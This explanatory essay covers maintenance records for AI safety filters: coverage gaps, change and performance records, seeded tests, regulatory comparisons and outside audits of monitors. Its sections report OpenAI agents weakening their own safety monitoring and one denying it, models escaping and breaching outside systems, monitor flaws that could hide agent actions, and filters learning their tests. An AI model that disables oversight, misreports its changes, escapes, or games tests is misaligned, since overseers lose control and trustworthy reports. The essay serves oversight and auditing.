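A hospital that rents its safety filter cannot watch the developer test an update. It has to rely on whatever the developer writes down, as does a regulator who visits once a year. A *maintenance record* is a dated record of a filter's versions, settings, coverage, outages, tests and repairs. It can contain three quite different kinds of evidence:

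| Record | Typical entries | What an inspector may infer | How the inference fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating record | Requests checked, outages, exempt users | The filter was on for this traffic | Some traffic bypassed both the filter and its log, or the filter ran and caught nothing |
| Change record | Version, threshold, reason, approver | Which change came before a problem, and which version to restore | Somebody made a change without recording it, or something outside the filter changed |
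| Performance record | Seeded tests, audits, time to repair | The filter catches about this share of this kind of harm | Real misuse differs from the tests, or the filter has learned the tests |

A *seeded test* is a known harmful example that a tester sends through a live filter to see whether the filter catches it.

### Whether the filter ran

A safety filter can run all year without checking a quarter of the requests. Its operating record therefore needs to give *coverage*, the share of requests the filter checked, as well as the hours it ran.

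OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, describes a system that reviews what AI agents do. The system monitors requests made through OpenAI's Responses interface, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the request preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. It does not cover requests made through the older Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks still apply. A hospital whose agent uses the older interface could learn from the guide that this system is not monitoring it. OpenAI also warns that the system's alerts are not a complete audit history.

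A filter's coverage limits its recall. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests it sees but sees only 75% of them, its overall recall is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71%. Gaps this large are realistic for monitors. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, outside researchers estimated that 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

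Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had a longer gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had turned off both the filters' blocking and their logging, so the gap did not show up in their logs.

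However, the raw transcripts still existed. If someone had compared the number of stored exchanges with the number the filter had logged, the gap should have been obvious within days. An operating record should include a second count that does not depend on the filter, perhaps from billing.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to attack the models. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but less so if Sonnet 5 missed many dangerous transcripts. Anthropic concluded that it probably had other gaps of this kind that it did not know about.

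Some gaps in safety filter coverage are deliberate. Anthropic said in 2025 that it let some users access models without these filters restricting the output. An operating record should list each exemption and the date it ends.

A filter can have full coverage and still not work. The reasoning filters that Leong limited to 16 tokens never returned a valid score, but a record that counted only how often the software called them would have shown full coverage.

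### What changed

A change record might show that on 4 March an engineer raised a filter's threshold from 5 to 6 because of complaints about blocked harmless messages, and that the head of safety approved the change. If harmful answers become more common on 5 March, the developer knows to check this change first and which setting to restore.

The timing could still be a coincidence. The hospital may have opened its chatbot to patients on the same day. Running the 5 March messages through the filter at both thresholds would show how much of the problem came from the new setting.

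An inspector should be most careful with an entry that reads "no changes". In one of Shire and Kim's tests, a filter's recall halved because the model beneath it had changed, even though the filter stayed the same. A useful change record therefore also covers the model, the router and the software that acts on the filter's scores.

The recorded reason for a change can be honest but wrong. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround from Claude's servers because they believed they had fixed the underlying bug. Even a perfect change record would have included their mistaken reason, although it would have helped them find the mistake later. An approver's name shows that somebody took responsibility for a change, but not that they looked at any test results.

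### A fall in recall that the block count hides

Suppose a developer sends 200 seeded tests through a filter before an update and 200 after it. The filter catches 190 the first time and 168 the second. Meanwhile, people are sending more harmful requests:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests caught | 190 of 200 (95%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Harmful requests a day | 10,000 | About 11,300 |
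| Harmful requests blocked | 9,500 | About 9,500 |
| Harmful requests missed | 500 | About 1,800 |

To check whether chance could explain the fall, divide it by its standard error. The two sets of tests together have a catch rate of 358 out of 400, or 0.895, so

z = (0.95 − 0.84) ÷ √(0.895 × 0.105 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.6

If the update had made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about once in 3,000 such comparisons.

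The number of blocks stays at about 9,500 a day, so a manager who watches it has no reason to worry, although more than three times as many harmful requests now get through. In practice, the manager would have only the first and third rows of the table, because nobody knows the true number of harmful requests.

Published counts can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that a classifier accounted for 2,018 of the 15,079 child safety reports the company sent to the US clearing house NCMEC in the first half of 2026. If the classifier's figure doubled in the next half-year, it might have improved, or Claude might have had more users.

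Two hundred tests are enough to reveal a fall of 11 points but not a small one. A fall from 95% to 92% would typically give a z of 1.2, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 tests before and 1,000 after, the same fall would give a z of about 2.7.

Using the same 200 tests both times makes the comparison sharper. Suppose the updated filter misses 24 tests that it used to catch and catches two that it used to miss. The other 174 results tell us nothing about the change, and

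z = (24 − 2) ÷ √(24 + 2) ≈ 4.3

A developer that reuses its tests may train the filter on them, perhaps by accident. One precaution is to keep half of the tests and replace the other half each time. If the filter then catches 99 of the 100 old tests and 84 of the 100 new ones, either the new tests are harder or the filter has learned the old ones.

Seeded tests also cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of. If a new kind of fraud spreads and the test set contains no examples of it, measured recall stays at 95% even if the filter misses it. The developer still needs random audits of real traffic, including the messages the filter allowed.

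A recorded incident can also serve as a seeded test. OpenAI replayed the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in through its newer monitors, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Because OpenAI expanded its monitors after the incident, the replay is much better evidence that they would catch a repeat of the break-in than that they would catch a new kind of attack. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks and audits of current traffic among its methods, and these are more likely to expose unfamiliar faults.

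### When the repair clock starts and stops

A performance record may also include repair times, which can be accurate but misleading. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors were using its models without permission. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological misuse. Anyone comparing repair times should also ask when each fault first had an effect.

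The end date recorded for a filter repair should be the date the live system passes a new test, since an engineer can release a fix that doesn't work. Waymo, for example, told Austin's school district that software updates were in place, but its taxis went on passing stopped school buses.

### The dispute over chatbots' voting answers

In October 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions from voters. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Claude's rate was about one in three. For example, when asked about voting in a Michigan district, it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

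Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the work through its programming interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards might not have been active. The testers said they had compared the interface with the website and got similar results.

Both could be right. The safeguards may have been on for the website but off for the interface, and made little difference to the answers to these questions. They may also have been off in both places. An operating record for each answer would distinguish these explanations if it listed the interface, the model version, the safeguards that ran and whether the answer was judged correct. Anthropic's explanation would hold if Claude was wrong 33% of the time without the safeguards and 5% with them, but not if it was still wrong 31% of the time with them.

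The safeguards include more than a filter. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists web searches for current information and a banner that sends Claude's users to a voting information service. Prem and Kshirsagar recorded these policies from outside but did not test how well the policies work.

Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that two of the company's models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time when tested on more than 600 prompts about the midterms. These figures are an operating record of how often a safeguard ran. They don't measure accuracy, since a model can search and still give the wrong deadline.

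Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes the same argument in 2024 over an earlier test, in which experts rated more than 130 answers to voting questions. Two companies blamed the results on the use of programming interfaces. Developers could largely prevent such disputes by returning a list of active safeguards with every answer, much as Azure already returns a note when its filter is down.

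Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. A change record would show when it made the changes, and asking the October questions again would show whether the answers had improved.

### Agents that weakened safety monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its AI agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine work and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

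A user who asks an agent what it changed has only the agent's answer. The system that applies the changes could keep an independent record that the agent cannot edit. For each change, the record would list the time, the component, the old and new settings, the account responsible and the approver. This would make a false denial by the agent easy to disprove. A missing approver could also trigger an alert before anyone asked about the change.

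The record would also supply some missing dates. OpenAI dates one case to 3 October, but for the other, ABC News gives only the date of discovery, 6 October. Nobody can calculate the detection delay in the second case without knowing when the monitoring stopped. Engineers could also combine the change record with an operating record to see how much work went unmonitored during that delay.

Neither record would explain the agents' behaviour, which OpenAI says it can't yet satisfactorily explain. The records also wouldn't help much if the approver read only the agent's own summary of the change. The approver needs to see the difference between the old and new settings.

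Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work its agents do, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. This is a sensible use of safety cases, but it needs up-to-date records. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues claim that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the AI is in use. They also assume that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the live system. An argument written at launch can't establish either point six months later. An operating record could show that the safeguards are still running, a change record could show that they are still the ones the testers attacked, and new tests could show that they still work.

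### Proof tests in industrial safety systems

Chemical plants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A fuel tank may have a switch that shuts off the flow when the level gets too high. The switch may sit idle for years, so if it fails, nobody notices until the tank overflows. Technicians therefore run *proof tests* at fixed intervals, simulating a high level and checking that the flow stops.

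If dangerous hidden failures occur at a rate λ and technicians test every T years, the safety system is out of action for an average share of the time of roughly

λ × T ÷ 2

This is because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. The formula assumes that failures are fairly rare and that repairs are immediate. Suppose a safety filter stops working without anyone noticing once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 per year. With monthly tests, it would be down about 2% of the time.

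Most tests can't reveal every kind of failure. Suppose monthly tests miss one failure in five, and that these missed failures occur at a rate of 0.1 a year and last until the developer replaces the filter after two years. They alone would put the filter out of action for about 0.1 × 2 ÷ 2, or 10%, of the time. Testing daily instead of monthly would almost eliminate the downtime from the other failures but would not reduce this 10%. A developer with such a filter should spend money on more varied tests before more frequent ones.

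The international standard for safety systems in process plants, IEC 61511, requires operators to record the date of each test, the tester, the device and the results, including the device's condition before and after the technician worked on it. If a technician frees a stuck switch on a tank, then tests it and writes "pass", the record doesn't show that the tank had no protection the day before. A safety filter's record should likewise include the first result of every test, before anyone retrains the filter or adjusts its threshold.

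Testing can cause a failure. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the vapour exploded. British regulators found that the people who used the tank's high-level switch had left it inoperable after a test, not understanding that it needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. Engineers can make similar mistakes with software, such as forgetting to switch off a test setting. A short seeded test, run through an ordinary user account after all other work has finished, would catch most of these.

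The comparison with industry is limited because a filter has to stop people who look for ways round it, while a switch only has to control fuel. A filter also tends to lose recall gradually, so its record needs a percentage, whereas a switch's record may need only a pass or a fail.

### Change-control plans for medical AI

Medical regulators worry about updates because a device that was safe when they approved it may not be safe after a change. Requiring a new application for every change would slow down improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore allows manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes before anyone makes them. Its guidance on plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

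- A description of the planned changes.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a change must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Other significant changes still need a new application.

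A plan for the filter in the seeded-test example might allow new thresholds and retraining on recent attacks, as long as recall stays above 90% and the filter blocks no more than 2% of harmless messages. The update that lowered recall to 84% would fail. Without a plan, a developer that wanted to release the update might decide after seeing the result that 84% was good enough. Pal and colleagues' process at Uber also sets standards before testing an update, but the company sets and enforces them itself.

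A plan works best for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. A hospital scanner's manufacturer may know a year ahead that it wants to add a new type of image, but a filter's developer doesn't know what attack will appear next week. The plan could allow the developer to make the filter stricter in an emergency and run the full tests afterwards. The FDA also authorises the plan before the manufacturer makes any changes under it, so an inspector still needs the change and performance records to check whether the manufacturer followed it.

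### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents up to date and retain them for ten years. The documents must describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime and include test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The system must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

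A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial, which resembles the FDA's approach.

The EU has postponed most of these duties until at least December 2027. They also apply to a safety filter only as part of a high-risk system, so they would not normally cover the filter on a general chatbot. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, because a company that discovered an 11-month gap like Anthropic's could already have deleted the logs from the gap's first five months.

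Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must keep technical documents on each model and give them to the AI Office on request. Companies that sign the code of practice also describe their safety measures in a report to the AI Office. They update the report when they have reason to think its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds, and each update explains what changed and why. The collapse of an important filter would probably prompt an update, but a small change to a filter's threshold might not, even though a series of small changes can do as much damage as one large one.

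The public sees less because the code asks companies to publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes more about its safeguards than the law requires. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for regular risk reports, which the company publishes with some redactions and aims to submit to outside reviewers. One of the company's reports has a section on changes to its safeguards since the previous report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company has also committed to keeping classifiers among its protections once its models reach certain levels of chemical and biological ability.

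Anthropic logs every change to the policy in a public changelog, but a changelog for the filters would be more useful to a hospital. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says that the company regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. A deployer would also need the date of each update and the test results from before and after it.

Developers sometimes publish changes in what their monitoring covers. After models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company's monitoring now covered most other internal uses of its most capable agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An inspector can infer from "most" that gaps remain, but not how large they are.

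### Good records of a poor filter

The most common objection to maintenance records is that they show how diligent a developer is, not how well the filter works. A developer can log every request, sign every change and still have a filter that misses half of the harmful requests. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, rated certain risks as very low while the contractor traffic was still unfiltered. The Next Web reports that the company later raised that rating to low and acknowledged that the earlier report had not considered its feedback platforms. The report had assessed the safeguards Anthropic knew about, and nobody had listed those platforms as a place where the safeguards were off.

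Performance records address part of this objection because they measure an effect. But a developer that writes its own seeded tests can write easy ones. An outside body could instead keep its own tests and send them through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer would not know when to expect them. Secrecy matters because a company that can detect a test can cheat on it, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The deception came to light only after independent researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

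Secret tests don't stay secret for long, because the developer logs every message. The outside body would have to keep writing new tests and disguise the accounts it used. It would also need the developer's advance permission to send harmful requests, or the developer might ban the accounts.

Anthropic has let government testers attack its classifiers before and after release, but this was a search for weaknesses rather than a measurement repeated after each update. Hartmann and colleagues came closer to this kind of measurement by testing commercial hate speech filters twice in 2024. No published study seems to have had an outside body run secret seeded tests through a commercial chatbot's filter over successive updates, so it is unclear how quickly developers would learn to recognise the tests.

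### Records that somebody has altered

A company that faces a fine or a lawsuit may be tempted to improve its records afterwards. A *tamper-evident log* makes this hard to hide. The software calculates a short code called a hash from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry = H(previous hash + new entry)

Each entry in the log has a hash, calculated from the entry and the previous hash by a function whose result changes completely if even one character changes. If somebody alters the entry for 4 March, its hash and every later hash change. The company could hide the alteration by recalculating them all, so it has to deposit the latest hash with an outsider every day. An inspector can then compare the deposited hashes with those in the log.

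Arranging the hashes in a tree lets an inspector confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million by checking about 20 hashes, without reading the other entries. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to help detect fraudulent security certificates.

A tamper-evident log protects what someone wrote, whether or not it was true. If an engineer records 190 catches when the filter made 168, the log preserves the wrong number. It also omits any event that nobody recorded, so it would not have revealed Anthropic's missing contractor traffic. An inspector would have to compare the log with an independent count of requests to catch omissions, and repeat some of the tests to catch false results. Studies have yet to show how often tamper-evident logs would expose unrecorded changes to an AI filter.

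### Records that could help attackers

A detailed maintenance record could help someone get past a filter, because it might reveal the threshold, the kinds of harm the filter detects badly and the hours when it was down. After Anthropic withdrew its covert limit on AI research in June 2026, it acknowledged that visible safeguards are easier to bypass, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. Its filter would therefore have to flag requests more broadly, including more legitimate work. Anthropic still called the secrecy the wrong choice.

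Much of a maintenance record can be public without helping attackers much. A developer could publish the date of each update, the filter's overall recall and any outages it has fixed, while keeping thresholds, test messages and current weaknesses private. OpenAI has gone further by stating publicly which interface its agent monitoring does not cover. That information may help attackers, but it will also help customers such as hospitals choose an interface.

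Inspectors can examine the private part of the records in confidence. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring of AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had to work on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.

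OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers have to trust that the summary is fair. Reviewers with confidential access can sometimes still criticize a company publicly. METR used non-public material from Anthropic in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and publicly concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. That review concerned the automation of research rather than filters.

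The OpenAI visit was a single pilot, and it examined monitors for the company's own agents, not the filters on customers' conversations. But it suggests that inspectors can find faults a company's own checks have missed. OpenAI said afterwards that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. To do so, they would need to return and repeat the same attacks.
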